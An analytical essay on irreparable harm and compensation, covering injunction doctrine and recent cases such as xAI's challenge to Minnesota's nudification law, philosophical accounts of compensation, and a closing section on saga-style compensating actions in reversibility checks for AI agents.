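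The justices unanimously rejected both approaches. Courts may not automatically deny an injunction because the plaintiff is willing to license, or grant one because the plaintiff won on the merits. The plaintiff must show that it has suffered an irreparable injury, that damages and other legal remedies are inadequate, that the balance of hardships favors an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. A plaintiff who fails to show all this may have to accept payment while the infringement continues.

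Two groups of justices gave opposite advice. Chief Justice Roberts observed that courts had historically granted injunctions in the vast majority of patent cases, because money is a poor way to protect a right to exclude others. Justice Kennedy worried that the threat of an injunction can give too much leverage to firms that use patents mainly to demand license fees, especially when the patent covers one small part of a product.

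*The Supreme Court and the New Equity* (Bray, 2015) describes *eBay* as one of eleven Supreme Court cases over about fifteen years that entrenched the rule Laycock had declared dead. *Winter* and the toll road case, *Grupo Mexicano*, are also among the eleven. The Court appealed to tradition without explaining why the old division between law and equity was worth keeping. Bray counts fourteen uses of "tradition" or a related word in the eight-page *eBay* opinion.

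Bray concedes that the Court's history of equity is artificial and sometimes plainly mistaken, but defends the Court's use of it. Many statutes authorize "equitable relief", so judges must give the phrase some meaning, and a simplified tradition is easier to apply than several centuries of inconsistent practice. Most scholars of remedies criticized the Court much more harshly. Laycock called *eBay* "a spectacular example of the confusion" that comes from arguing about remedies without a specialist.

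Bray's eleven cases do not refute Laycock's argument that the stated requirement does not predict the result, because the cases set out what judges must require. Bray also notes that some of the eleven decisions restricted remedies and others expanded them.

Boudreaux thinks *eBay* confused preliminary and permanent injunctions by turning irreparable harm, a factor in the preliminary test, into a separate requirement for a permanent injunction. After trial, the plaintiff is no longer waiting for a judgment, so the factor has no meaning of its own. At that stage, courts traditionally asked only whether damages would be an adequate remedy. Boudreaux thinks this is why some judges now read "irreparable" as "serious".

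He is right that the first two factors overlap. It is hard to think of a reparable injury that damages can't adequately remedy. The first factor is also oddly worded, since it refers to an injury the plaintiff "has suffered", and an injunction can't prevent an injury that has already happened. But the Court had paired the two requirements long before *eBay* (2006). In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), it wrote that injunctions had always depended on "irreparable injury and the inadequacy of legal remedies". Lawyers had probably been using two phrases for one idea, and the Court then listed them as separate factors in *eBay*.

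Boudreaux is mainly concerned with environmental law, where plaintiffs usually want the pollution to stop rather than money. Under *eBay*, a judge can find that a company is breaking an environmental statute and still let it continue. He contrasts this with *TVA v. Hill* (1978), in which the Supreme Court stopped a federal agency from finishing a dam because it threatened the snail darter, a small fish not known to live anywhere else. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that Congress had already given endangered species the highest priority, so judges should not weigh the competing interests themselves.

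Boudreaux proposes that an injunction should normally follow from proof of a continuing violation, with an exception for compelling national interests. This would give judges a clearer rule, but the 1982 case is an obstacle to it, as is *eBay*. The Navy had been dropping bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico without the permit that the Clean Water Act required, and the Supreme Court held that the trial judge could let the exercises continue while the Navy applied for one. Federal judges could therefore let a proven violation continue, at least temporarily, long before *eBay* was decided in 2006.

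### What the grant rates show

If *eBay* changed results as well as opinions, it should have changed how often judges grant injunctions. *Permanent Injunctions in Patent Litigation After eBay* (2016), by law professor Christopher Seaman, covers 218 decisions from May 2006 to the end of 2013 in which a patent owner had won and the infringer opposed a permanent injunction. Judges granted 72.5% of the requests. Firms that make money mainly by enforcing patents succeeded in 4 of 25 cases (16%), while other owners succeeded in 80%.

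Before *eBay*, patent owners who won nearly always got an injunction. Afterward that rate fell, most sharply for owners who don't make products. The drop poses a problem for Laycock's thesis, because these were final judgments. A firm that only sells licenses loses a fee that a court can estimate and order the infringer to pay, so judges may have refused injunctions because money could compensate for the harm. But they may also have shared Kennedy's worry about leverage. In that case the real reason was hardship to the defendant, as Laycock would have predicted. The percentages are consistent with either explanation.

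The environmental figures cover preliminary injunctions. Sibley and Caulder (2017), in *An Empirical Look at Preliminary Injunctions in Challenges Under Environmental Protection Laws*, collected 131 trial court rulings issued after *Winter*. Both worked in a law firm's energy and environmental litigation group. They compared circuits that require a full showing on all four factors with circuits that use a sliding scale, and counted an injunction granted in part as half a grant. The table combines their yearly figures into rates for two periods.

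| Rulings | Requests | Granted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 131 | 37.5 | 29% |
| Circuits requiring all four factors | 20 | 4.5 | 23% |
| Sliding scale circuits | 86 | 25 | 29% |
| Circuits that had not chosen a test | 25 | 8 | 32% |
| 2009 to 2011 | 54 | 23 | 43% |
| 2012 to 2016 | 70 | 13 | 19% |

Sibley and Caulder suggest that plaintiffs do worse where judges insist on all four factors, but the difference is too small to show this. With two more injunctions, the stricter circuits would have had the highest grant rate of the three groups. The circuits also hear different kinds of cases. Washington, D.C., had not chosen a test, and its judges granted only 10% of requests, the lowest rate in the country.

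The fall over time is much larger. Morath found little change after *Winter* but stopped counting after three years, and the big drop came later. In 2014 judges granted only one in 20 of the injunctions sought. *Winter* may have taken several years to change how judges ruled, but environmental groups may also have brought weaker cases, or judges may have granted fewer injunctions for unrelated reasons. Sibley and Caulder acknowledge that their search missed trial judges' oral rulings, so the size of the drop is also uncertain.

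Their appendix is more useful for testing Laycock's idea, because it lists the factors on which each plaintiff failed. In the First through Eighth Circuits, judges refused 26 requests outright. In five of them, irreparable harm was the only factor missing. In 12, the plaintiff failed on both irreparable harm and the merits, and usually on the other factors too. In the remaining nine, the judge relied on factors other than irreparable harm.

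So the requirement alone decided about one refusal in five. That is more than "almost never", though the figure comes from preliminary injunctions, where Laycock expected the requirement to matter. The true share might be higher, because a judge who has already decided that the plaintiff will probably lose has little reason to examine the harm carefully. Some of the 12 plaintiffs might have failed on harm alone even with a better legal case.

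### When judges presume irreparable harm

In some areas of law, judges have assumed irreparable harm once the plaintiff shows that she will probably win. The requirement then has little effect on the outcome, which usually depends on the merits.

The best-known example is free speech. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), the new Democratic sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, had dismissed or threatened to dismiss employees because they were Republicans. The Supreme Court agreed that they could have a preliminary injunction. Justice Brennan wrote in the lead opinion that losing First Amendment freedoms "for even minimal periods of time, unquestionably constitutes irreparable injury". Only two other justices joined that opinion in full, but lower courts have repeated the sentence ever since.

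By contrast, the Court had relied on back pay two years earlier in *Sampson v. Murray*. The difference is that the sheriff's employees could keep their jobs by supporting the other party. An employee who gave in would lose no wages, so back pay could not make up for the months in which he kept his opinions to himself.

DiSarro argues in *A Farewell to Harms* that courts should stop presuming irreparable harm in constitutional cases. Most federal appeals courts do presume it, though some limit the presumption to certain rights. DiSarro's main objection is that many constitutional violations do little or no harm. Juries often award a token sum for them, and the Supreme Court does not let anyone presume damages. Plaintiffs can easily prove harm when it is obvious, and judges should not assume it otherwise.

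He also worries about the effect on constitutional law. More than 95% of these suits end before trial, and an early injunction often pushes the defendant to settle. A judge's hurried prediction may therefore be the only ruling on an important question. DiSarro would limit plaintiffs who can't prove irreparable harm to a declaratory judgment, in which a court states what the law is without ordering anyone to do anything.

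That alternative, a declaratory judgment, normally comes at the end of the case, as damages do, so it does nothing for a candidate who wants to hand out leaflets before an election next month. DiSarro's point about proof is stronger. The candidate can easily show a judge the date of the election. But a company that says a regulation violates its rights may have suffered only compliance costs, and a judge who has to identify the harm will notice this. The two courts in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon disagreed about whether the company had to show any harm beyond the violation itself.

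Presuming that a violation would cause irreparable harm also does not show that one is likely. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana, Terry Doughty, restricted government officials' contacts with social media companies about misinformation. He refused the government's request to suspend the order. Above the Law's *Fifth Circuit Pauses Ban on Biden Admin Flagging Online Misinformation* (2023) quotes him as writing that even a brief First Amendment violation is "always irreparable injury". The next year the Supreme Court threw out the injunction because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials were likely to cause the platforms to suppress their posts in the future.

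Copyright owners used to enjoy a similar presumption. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, quotes Lemley and Volokh as saying that it reduced the whole test to a "simple inquiry into likelihood of success on the merits". After *eBay*, appeals courts began to abandon the presumption. The federal appeals court in New York did so in 2010 in *Salinger*, the case about the unauthorized sequel. The Ninth Circuit followed in *Flexible Lifeline Systems v. Precision Lift* (2011), a dispute over drawings of aircraft maintenance stands. The trial judge had presumed irreparable harm and granted a preliminary injunction. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back because the plaintiff now had to prove that irreparable harm was likely.

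Suppose a photographer sells poster licenses for $200 each, and a shop prints one of her pictures without paying. Under the old presumption, she could probably have stopped the shop before trial just by showing that it had copied her picture. Now the shop can argue that she has lost only the $200 fee. She needs evidence of another loss, such as a gallery dropping her because the posters made her work seem less valuable.

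Judges had started to make trademark owners prove irreparable harm too, but Congress restored a presumption of it in the Trademark Modernization Act of 2020. The presumption applies to owners who show a violation, or a likely one if the case has not reached judgment. Customers use a trademark to identify who made a product. If a stranger sells bad shoes under a shoemaker's name, some buyers will never come back to her, and she will have trouble finding out who they were. The presumption spares her from having to prove this harm, which is likely but nearly impossible to document.

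The defendant can still rebut the presumption of irreparable harm, often by showing that the plaintiff waited too long. A Minnesota case from May 2026 concerned the Duluth Harbor Monsters, a football team, and a rival brand called the Minnesota Monsters. According to *plaintiff delay affects irreparable harm and balance of equities* (2026), a blog post on the ruling, the judge thought the plaintiff had made a "strong showing" of infringement. He refused an injunction anyway because of the plaintiff's delay, and did not mention the presumption, which Congress wrote into law in 2020.

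### Delay and free speech: *xAI v. Ellison*

Delay in suing can count against an injunction because it is evidence of what the plaintiff believes. If a woman says her neighbor's drilling will bring her house down any day but waits a year to sue, a judge may reasonably wonder whether she believed it. The inference is weaker if she spent the year trying to settle or did not know about the drilling.

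In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, applied this reasoning to a free speech case, *Kohls v. Ellison*. A Minnesota law passed in May 2023 bans spreading certain deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images, to influence an election. Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared a fake video of Kamala Harris, asked for a preliminary injunction 16 months after the law passed. She had voted for the law herself. She argued that the delay should be counted from the 2024 amendments, but these had not changed the basic ban. The judges held that her unexplained delay was enough to defeat the request, and added that different considerations would apply to a permanent injunction. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reprints much of the decision.

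A larger dispute followed that summer over a new Minnesota law. The law bars companies from letting users make realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. It took effect on August 1, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool can edit photos, says the law restricts protected speech. It sued on July 27, almost twelve weeks after the law was enacted, and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank of the U.S. District Court, District of Minnesota (2026), refused on July 31, writing that the delay "suggests that harm is not immediate".

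On September 4 the judge also refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because xAI had not sued sooner. He thought the delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", according to the state Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports two further reasons, that xAI had not shown it was likely to lose money or users soon and that it had already changed Grok for people in Minnesota.

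Frank also found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" toward the state. In his order, quoted by All Rise News, he noted that fake sexual images often stay online forever. He cited a study estimating that one AI editing tool produced 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them showing children. The people in those pictures also have a strong claim to irreparable harm, since a later payment would not remove the pictures from strangers' computers.

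The judge did not predict who would win. Mike Masnick made the sharpest criticism of this in Techdirt (2026), complaining that the judge had focused on the timing of the suit and never engaged with the First Amendment. The law does not require that the person in the picture objected, and its definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh. Masnick cites an example from Kathryn Tewson, a critic of the law who dislikes both AI tools and Musk. If she asked Grok to put her in a bikini in her own photo, Grok would break the law by complying.

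Frank's decision to leave out the merits mattered more here than in most cases. The Eighth Circuit has held that a plaintiff who shows a likely violation of free speech generally satisfies the other requirements for a preliminary injunction. Frank never asked whether a violation was likely, so he did not apply that rule. He could reply that *Kohls* had just allowed a judge to refuse an injunction because of delay without deciding the constitutional question.

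But *Kohls* was an easier case. Franson waited while a law that she said threatened her speech was already in force. xAI sued before the law it challenged took effect, so it had not yet put up with the alleged harm. Twelve weeks is also not very long for a company to study a new statute and prepare a constitutional challenge. Suing five days before the deadline was still unfair to the state and the judge, who had almost no time to respond, and that was a good reason to refuse the emergency order in July. It was a much weaker reason by September, after both sides had filed full arguments and Frank had held a hearing.

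The changes to Grok are also ambiguous evidence. Frank took them as a sign that xAI did not urgently need protection, but when someone claims a right to speak, staying silent to avoid a fine is the injury. Whether the changes show such harm depends on what they blocked. xAI's own rules already forbade users to undress real people, so it has little basis to complain about losing those images. Ticong also reports that the company was blocking or otherwise moderating over 10% more image-editing requests from Minnesota. If some of those requests were lawful, their users lost something that damages would not restore, regardless of how quickly xAI hired lawyers.

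The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued in its brief that xAI had alleged only financial harm and that financial harm is not irreparable. The second claim is wrong when the defendant is immune from suits for money, as states usually are in federal court. The Eighth Circuit accepted in 1996 that an economic loss can be irreparable if the plaintiff can't recover it. The state argued more persuasively that xAI had offered little proof of any loss.

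xAI appealed on the day of the ruling and disputed that it had delayed. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may have thought that xAI would probably win, or that Frank had made too much of the delay, or both. If the state eventually wins, it can enforce the law from then on, but it will not be able to retrieve images that people made and shared in the meantime.

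## Is a harm undone once it has been paid for?

When a driver wrecks a plumber's van and an insurer pays for another one, the plumber can go back to work, but there is still one van fewer. The payment moves the loss to the insurer without getting rid of it. Judges rarely discuss this because they have to decide between two parties, and the plumber has little left to claim.

When an insurer pays a plumber for the loss of his van, it compensates him by giving him something else, usually money, in place of what he lost. Restoration would mean returning the original van to its earlier state. The political philosopher Robert Goodin draws the same distinction in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), though he calls restoration "restitution". Some harms allow both remedies, some only one, and some neither.

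| | Someone can restore the earlier state | Nobody can restore the earlier state |
|---|---|---|
| Money is a good substitute | Money wrongly taken | A mass-produced car destroyed |
| Money is a poor substitute | A ban on speech, later lifted | A death |

If a bank wrongly takes $500 from a customer, it can put $500 back, and the customer won't care that these are different dollars. Nobody can restore a burned-out car, but the owner can buy another if it was an ordinary one, like the Ford Fiesta in Goodin's example. Goodin adds that this works only if the owner felt no sentimental attachment to the old car.

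The ban on speech is harder to place. Suppose a town unlawfully stops a candidate from handing out leaflets, and a judge lifts the ban six weeks later. She can hand out leaflets again, but she can't get the six weeks back, and nobody can say how much money would make up for them. If the election was in the fifth week, lifting the ban did her little good. A harm can therefore stop being restorable while a court is still considering it, which helps explain why judges treat even short bans on speech as irreparable.

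A death allows neither remedy, since any damages go to someone else.

### What makes a loss irreversible?

Some harms seem to count as irreparable in injunction law simply because nobody can reverse them, as the law professor Cass Sunstein argues in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2017). He describes three ways a loss can be irreparable. In one, nothing can restore the earlier state. One of his examples is a soldier who permanently loses the use of his leg. In another, people can do something, but not enough, as when a company fells a four-hundred-year-old wood and plants saplings.

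Sometimes outsiders can't know whether a payment is enough to undo a harm. Suppose a clinic leaks a patient's psychiatric notes and pays her $10,000. If she says she still dreads going to work, a judge can't check whether another $10,000 would help, and she may not know either. The payment may have been enough, but a court that relied on it would be guessing that it was.

*Sunstein on Irreparability, Irreversibility, and Injunctions* (2018), a blog post by a reader interested in patents, points out that Sunstein does not discuss defendants who can't pay, although the doctrine covers them. The furniture dealer's $80,000 loss, for example, is irreparable only because the roofer can't pay it.

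Sunstein's practical proposal is the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, which he had already set out in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under this principle, when a decision might cause an irreversible loss and better information is expected, decision-makers should be willing to pay a premium to keep things as they are until they have that information.

He relies on a 1974 article by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher about whether to log or preserve a redwood forest. Suppose logging would earn $10 million, and the standing forest will turn out to be worth either nothing or $16 million, with equal odds. If the authorities had to decide now, logging would be the better choice, because the standing forest is worth only $8 million on average. But if a study will reveal the true figure next year, they can wait, then log the forest if it is worth nothing and keep it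 if it is worth $16 million. That plan is worth $13 million on average, so they should be willing to pay up to $3 million for the delay.

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) himself raises the objection that almost every act is irreversible in some respect, because time runs in one direction. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. If the government delays an oil project for five years, nobody will have the oil during those years. Whether an act is irreversible also depends on how one describes it. The government can tear up a highway, but it cannot change the fact that the land was under one in May. A rule that required extra caution before every irreversible act would therefore require it before almost every act, including the cautious one.

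He answers that permanence alone doesn't matter much. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but preventing it doesn't require a special principle. He suggests two narrower meanings of irreversibility. In economics, an investment is irreversible if the investor cannot recover its cost, and making it gives up the chance to wait and learn. In environmental ethics, a loss is irreversible if it destroys something unique, such as a species of tiger, that people do not value in the way they value money. This doesn't make the tigers infinitely valuable, since people will pay only a limited amount to protect them.

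Under either meaning, a decision can cause irreversible losses whichever way it goes. Cutting the use of fossil fuels may increase reliance on nuclear power, which also has irreversible risks, and factories can't recover what they spend on cleaner equipment. Federal courts faced the same problem with logging roads. They usually protected forests, but they made an exception when blocking a road would have kept crews from removing diseased trees and the disease could have spread.

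Sunstein admits that he has no formula for such cases. Anyone who applies his principle has to name the specific loss, then judge how bad it would be and what it would cost to prevent.

### Can economists put a price on commercial harm?

In *Is Harm Ever Irreparable?*, the text of a 2011 lecture, Sidak (2017) argues that judges in disputes between businesses are too quick to decide that money can't repair a harm. Sidak chairs an economics consultancy, so he may have a professional interest in the claim that experts can calculate damages, but his arguments don't depend on that interest.

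Sidak considers three meanings an economist might give to irreparable harm. The usual one is harm that nobody can measure with confidence. In a 2006 patent case against Microsoft, a small company called z4 argued that nobody could calculate how successful it would have been without the infringement. Sidak finds this hard to believe as a general rule. Economists now have cheap computing, better statistical methods and far more data, and federal judges regularly admit their estimates as evidence. The law also doesn't require an exact figure, only a reasonable inference from the evidence.

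In patent cases, judges already estimate damages by asking what license fee the two sides would have agreed on. Suppose a bicycle company uses a rival's patented hinge. The hinge earns the company $50,000 more than the best alternative design would, so it would pay at most $50,000 for a license. Granting the license would cost the rival $30,000 in lost sales, so the rival would accept no less than that. A reasonable fee is therefore between $30,000 and $50,000.

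If the license would instead cost the rival $80,000, no fee would suit both sides. Sidak suspects judges in such cases prefer to call the harm unmeasurable and grant an injunction, because they don't want to announce a price the infringer would never have agreed to pay. His explanation is plausible, but he calls it a conjecture and offers no evidence.

His case is convincing for an established product with years of sales figures, but weaker for a new company like z4, whose main loss may be a business that never got started. Courts also have a special reason to accept rough estimates after the harm has happened, because otherwise the victim would often get nothing. Before the harm happens, a judge can still prevent it, so being able to estimate it roughly is a much weaker reason to allow it.

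In a second sense, harm is irreparable when it exceeds the wrongdoer's assets. Sidak doubts that this requires an injunction, because the victim can become a creditor in bankruptcy or take over the wrongdoer's company. He mentions a California trade secret case in which the victim won a billion-dollar verdict and ended up with damages and part of the other company, whose chief executive had to leave. Those remedies work when the wrongdoer owns a valuable company. A bankruptcy court can divide the roofer's $5,000 among his creditors, but it can't produce the other $75,000 he owes the furniture dealer.

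Sidak favors the third meaning, that harm is irreparable if it destroys value rather than merely transferring it. When an infringer takes $20,000 of profit from a patent owner, the money still exists, and a court can order the infringer to hand it over. But if the patent owner responds by abandoning its research, customers may never get the product it would have led to, and nobody else gains what they lost. Sidak thinks these lost inventions are probably the most serious irreparable harm from infringement. They are also hard to measure, so even he accepts that some commercial harm may be impossible to calculate.

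Sidak's definition is quite far from the legal one. The plumber's wrecked van is destroyed value, but every court would call the loss compensable. If a thief keeps a family's only portrait of a grandmother in perfect condition, he has transferred it without destroying anything, but money would be a poor remedy. Sidak's definition is more useful to someone who cares about everybody affected, because it counts losses that remain after one party pays the other.

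### New means or new ends

Goodin distinguishes two kinds of compensation by what they allow the victim to do. Means-replacing compensation gives people another way to pursue the goals they already had, as an artificial limb does for someone who has lost a leg. Ends-displacing compensation gives them something different to enjoy. His example is an all-expenses-paid Mediterranean cruise for a bereaved person.

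An economist might see no important difference, because a widow would have no grounds for complaint if the cruise were lavish enough to leave her as satisfied overall as she was before. The cruise might also cost less than any alternative. Goodin replies that she would be as well off but "differently off". Most people think a government needs a good reason to take from one person and give to another. Goodin thinks it also needs a good reason to take away something a person has built her life around and give her more of something else.

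He gives two arguments for this. One is that a life has more value when its parts fit together over time, although he concedes that some people prefer a less coherent life. The better argument is that respecting people's autonomy means respecting the choices they have actually made. The widow might once have been equally content with a life of travel, but she chose a marriage, and nobody asked her to exchange it.

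The same distinction explains why a market price is reassuring. Goodin thinks the price matters less than whether the victim can buy another of the same thing. The Duke of Somerset's altarpiece had a price, but there was no market where he could buy another.

When people buy insurance, they seem to recognize that money cannot replace some losses. The owners of a stolen Constable painting had insured it for only a small fraction of its value. Their vicar explained that they had never meant to sell it and could never replace it, so there was no point in insuring it fully. Goodin also borrows an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser. A woman might pay $5,000 for treatment that cuts her risk of breast cancer from 10% to 5%, which implies that avoiding the loss of a breast is worth $100,000 to her. She could still sensibly refuse to pay another $5,000 for $100,000 of insurance, because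 the payout would not restore her breast.

British compensation schemes offer weaker support. Researchers at Oxford studied 18 kinds of financial support for ill and injured people in the 1970s and found that only four or five paid anything for pain or lost abilities. Goodin takes this as a sign that societies prefer to replace like with like. But lost wages are also easier to calculate than pain, and governments want to limit spending.

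The two kinds of compensation are also less separate than he suggests. An artificial leg lets someone walk to work but perhaps not run a marathon. For most serious injuries, money probably replaces some of what the victim could do before and offers other pleasures in place of the rest. In other cases, neither kind may work. *The Irreplaceability of Place*, an article about small island states whose people may lose their homeland, argues that both kinds fail for such a loss, and that offering people other satisfactions can sometimes add to the harm.

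Goodin still wants victims to receive whatever compensation is possible, but he objects to using the prospect of compensation to justify a harm in advance. A government can pay £100,000 to the widow of a soldier killed by a sniper, but it shouldn't use that sum in deciding whether to buy flak jackets, as though the payment would make up for the death. A policy that causes an irreplaceable loss may still be right for other reasons, but the government can't defend it by pointing out that it will compensate the victims.

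Goodin's last example is a survey for a proposed third London airport. Officials asked residents what price would compensate them for moving to another area, and 8% said they would not move at any price. Some might have named a figure if the interviewer had persisted, since people can say "never" in a survey without giving anything up. Goodin takes their answer to mean that even £5 million would not have replaced their friends and neighbors. He accepts that the government might still have good reasons to build the airport.

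### A price or a veto

The residents were objecting partly to the amount of money and partly to having no choice. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, offer a way to separate these complaints. If a property rule protects a right, anyone who wants it must buy it at a price its owner accepts, so the owner can refuse. If a liability rule protects it, someone else may take or destroy it by paying a price that the state sets, even if the owner would have asked for more. If a right is inalienable, its owner can't sell it.

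The same right can have all three kinds of protection. A homeowner can refuse a neighbor who wants to buy her house, but the government can take the house for a road and pay what it considers a fair price. If she is drunk, the law might not let her sell at all.

An injunction works like a veto, since the defendant needs the plaintiff's agreement to go ahead. A judge who refuses a preliminary injunction because damages would be adequate lets the defendant act now and pay later, at a price the plaintiff did not choose.

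Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* summarizes the usual advice to law students: a veto works better when the right is hard to value and the two sides can bargain easily, and a price works better when the value is clearer and bargaining is difficult. If a city needs 200 plots for a railway, for example, one owner with a veto could block the whole line. According to *Optional Law in Property*, many later writers have disputed the claim that a veto is more efficient when bargaining is easy.

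Efficiency is not the only reason to give someone a veto. Goodin imagines somebody selling his house without asking him and getting an excellent price. He might have agreed to the sale, but he didn't, and the price does not change that. The payer may also hand over the money without acknowledging that anyone did wrong. Hayenhjelm, in *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos*, distinguishes payments that express regret from payments that only make up a loss, and notes that most writers think money can't fully repair a moral wrong without an apology or punishment.

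In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asks why the law should forbid anything if wrongdoers always paid full compensation. One of his answers is that the wrongdoer would keep all the benefit of the exchange. Suppose a farmer would accept $10,000 for a field that would earn a developer $50,000. In a voluntary sale, they might settle on $30,000. If the developer may simply take the field and pay full compensation, he pays $10,000 and keeps the entire $40,000 gain. The farmer is no worse off than before, but he has lost the chance to bargain for a share.

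A court could fix this by awarding the price the two would have agreed on, which is what American judges try to do in patent cases. Nozick's other main answer, about fear, is harder to deal with. Someone who breaks an arm in an accident might later feel that the damages made up for it. But if a stranger announced that he might break her arm next month and would pay her the same amount if he did, she would spend the month afraid. The stranger could add something for her fear when he paid her, but the people he frightened and never injured would get nothing.

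This argument doesn't rule out every case of acting first and paying later. Few people fear that somebody will borrow their ladder in an emergency. Nozick leaves some room for acts that people don't fear, especially when getting consent in advance would be very difficult. A driver, for example, can't find and negotiate with everyone she might hit.

Nozick also thinks that people who forbid a risky activity may owe compensation to those they stop. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he allows a dominant protection agency to stop outsiders from enforcing their own rights, because their methods put others at risk, but requires the agency to compensate those outsiders. He would require this even when the ban is justified, whereas an injunction bond pays only when the injunction was wrongful.

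### Why no sum pays for a death

In *Trying to Value a Life*, Broome (1978) applies the idea of full compensation to government projects. Under the compensation test, officials ask each person who would lose from a project how much money would fully make up for the loss, and each person who would benefit how much they would pay for the project. If the benefits total more than the losses, the winners can pay the losers and still have something left, so nobody ends up worse off.

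Let U stand for how well off a person is, given what has happened to them and how much money they have. Full compensation is the sum *c* that solves this equation:

U(after the loss, money + *c*) = U(before the loss, money)

For a destroyed car, *c* is roughly the price of another car. For an immediate death, no value of *c* works, because money does nothing for someone who is dead. Broome sets inheritance aside to keep the argument simple. This omission matters because a parent might accept certain death for a large enough payment to her children, although the children would be the ones to receive the money.

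Economists had tried to avoid this problem by pricing the risk of death instead. Most people accept small risks in return for money or convenience. Britain's safety regulator, in a passage Wolff quotes, explained that valuing the prevention of a fatality at £1 million means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce a risk of death by one in 100,000. The regulator warned readers not to confuse the £1 million figure with the compensation due for a real person's death.

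Broome's argument shows why the warning is necessary. Suppose a project adds a one in 100,000 risk of death for each of 100,000 people, and each accepts £10 in return. On average, one of them will die. The 99,999 survivors are unharmed and have £10. The person who died received the same £10, but accepted it only because nobody knew who would die.

In one of his examples, a computer has put the names of the people a project will kill in a sealed box. The project passes the test only while the box stays shut, because those people would refuse any sum if they knew they would die. In another, the government wants to close the only center that treats a rare disease, and it already has test results showing who will die without treatment. It can compensate everyone cheaply for a small risk as long as it doesn't tell them the results. The method can even rank a project that kills a thousand unknown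 people above one that kills a single known person.

It could also count some deaths as costing nothing. If people ignore a risk of one in ten million, a country of fifty million could kill five people at random without owing anyone compensation.

The sealed box is persuasive because officials could open it. Nobody could know in advance who will die on the roads next year, so people who accept that risk are not being tricked. Broome thinks this makes no difference, because somebody will still die and no payment will compensate that person. He is right about the compensation, but the risk might be fair for another reason, for example because everyone exposed to it agreed and could expect to benefit.

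A person can accept small risks for money and still refuse any sum for certain death. *How to value a person's life* explains that money becomes less useful to someone as her risk of dying rises, because she is less likely to be alive to spend it. She will therefore want more than a thousand times as much money for a risk a thousand times greater. If death is certain and money is worthless to her afterwards, no amount is enough.

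The evidence used to price small risks is also disputed. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a blog post, quotes an example in which lumberjacks earn an extra $1,000 a year for work that kills one in 1,000 of them, which would put the value of a "statistical life" at $1 million. Its author, persuaded by the economist Peter Dorman, replies that there is no evidence that workers demand higher wages for deadlier jobs. If Dorman is right, some people who seem to have accepted a risk for money may have received no extra pay for it.

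Broome compares money with roses. Perhaps no number of roses would compensate someone for a day of rain, but that only shows that roses are a bad measure of large losses. Money can measure more than roses can, but it can't measure a death, so Broome does not conclude that a life is infinitely valuable. The compensation test can therefore show that a project is worthwhile if everyone receives full payment, but a project that fails the test because someone will die is not necessarily wrong.

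Suppose building a new tunnel will probably kill two of its builders and prevent fifty deaths a year on a mountain road. Preventing those deaths may well justify digging the tunnel, but the builders' extra pay cannot, because the two who die won't be able to use it.

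## How do reversibility checks for AI agents treat compensation?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as programs that edit files, send email or book flights. The model writes a request to use a tool, for example to cancel an order, and ordinary software carries it out. A developer can add a check between these two steps that lets the request through, refuses it, or holds it until a person approves it.

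Holding every request would defeat the purpose of using an agent, so some researchers propose holding only the actions that are hardest to undo. Their schemes usually include a class between reversible and irreversible, called *compensable*. The term comes from database engineering, where it means something different from compensable harm in law.

### Sagas and compensating actions

Sagas began as a way to make databases faster. A long transaction can tie up records for hours while many short transactions wait. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting the long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, so that other transactions can run in between. The database guarantees that it will either finish every step or run compensating transactions to amend the completed ones. If the fourth step fails, it offsets the third, then the second, then the first.

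The drawback is that other people can see the result of each step as soon as that step finishes, possibly long before the whole saga ends. Suppose a theater's booking system reserves the last seat for a customer, and then her card payment fails. The compensating transaction makes the seat available again, but someone else who wanted it has already bought a ticket for another show. The database has no record of him, so no step in the saga offsets his loss.

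Programmers now also use sagas for tasks that involve separate services. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas*, an online explanation for engineers, uses the example of booking a trip. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the same idea to AI agents. In its example, agents book a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home, and each booking has a matching cancellation. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight to Berlin, and then plans again. It stores confirmation numbers and cancellation deadlines outside the model, because models lose track of details during long tasks.

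Chang and Geng describe the result of a failed sequence as a "coherently compensated return to the original state". But in their example, the agent cancels the flight "with applicable fees". If the fees come to $180, this compensating action leaves the traveler with no bookings, as before, but $180 poorer, and nobody has paid her anything. Their experiments do not test this problem, because they used scheduling puzzles. In one, Claude 3.7 replanned a family's Thanksgiving after a flight delay, but its plan left the turkey in the oven with nobody at home.

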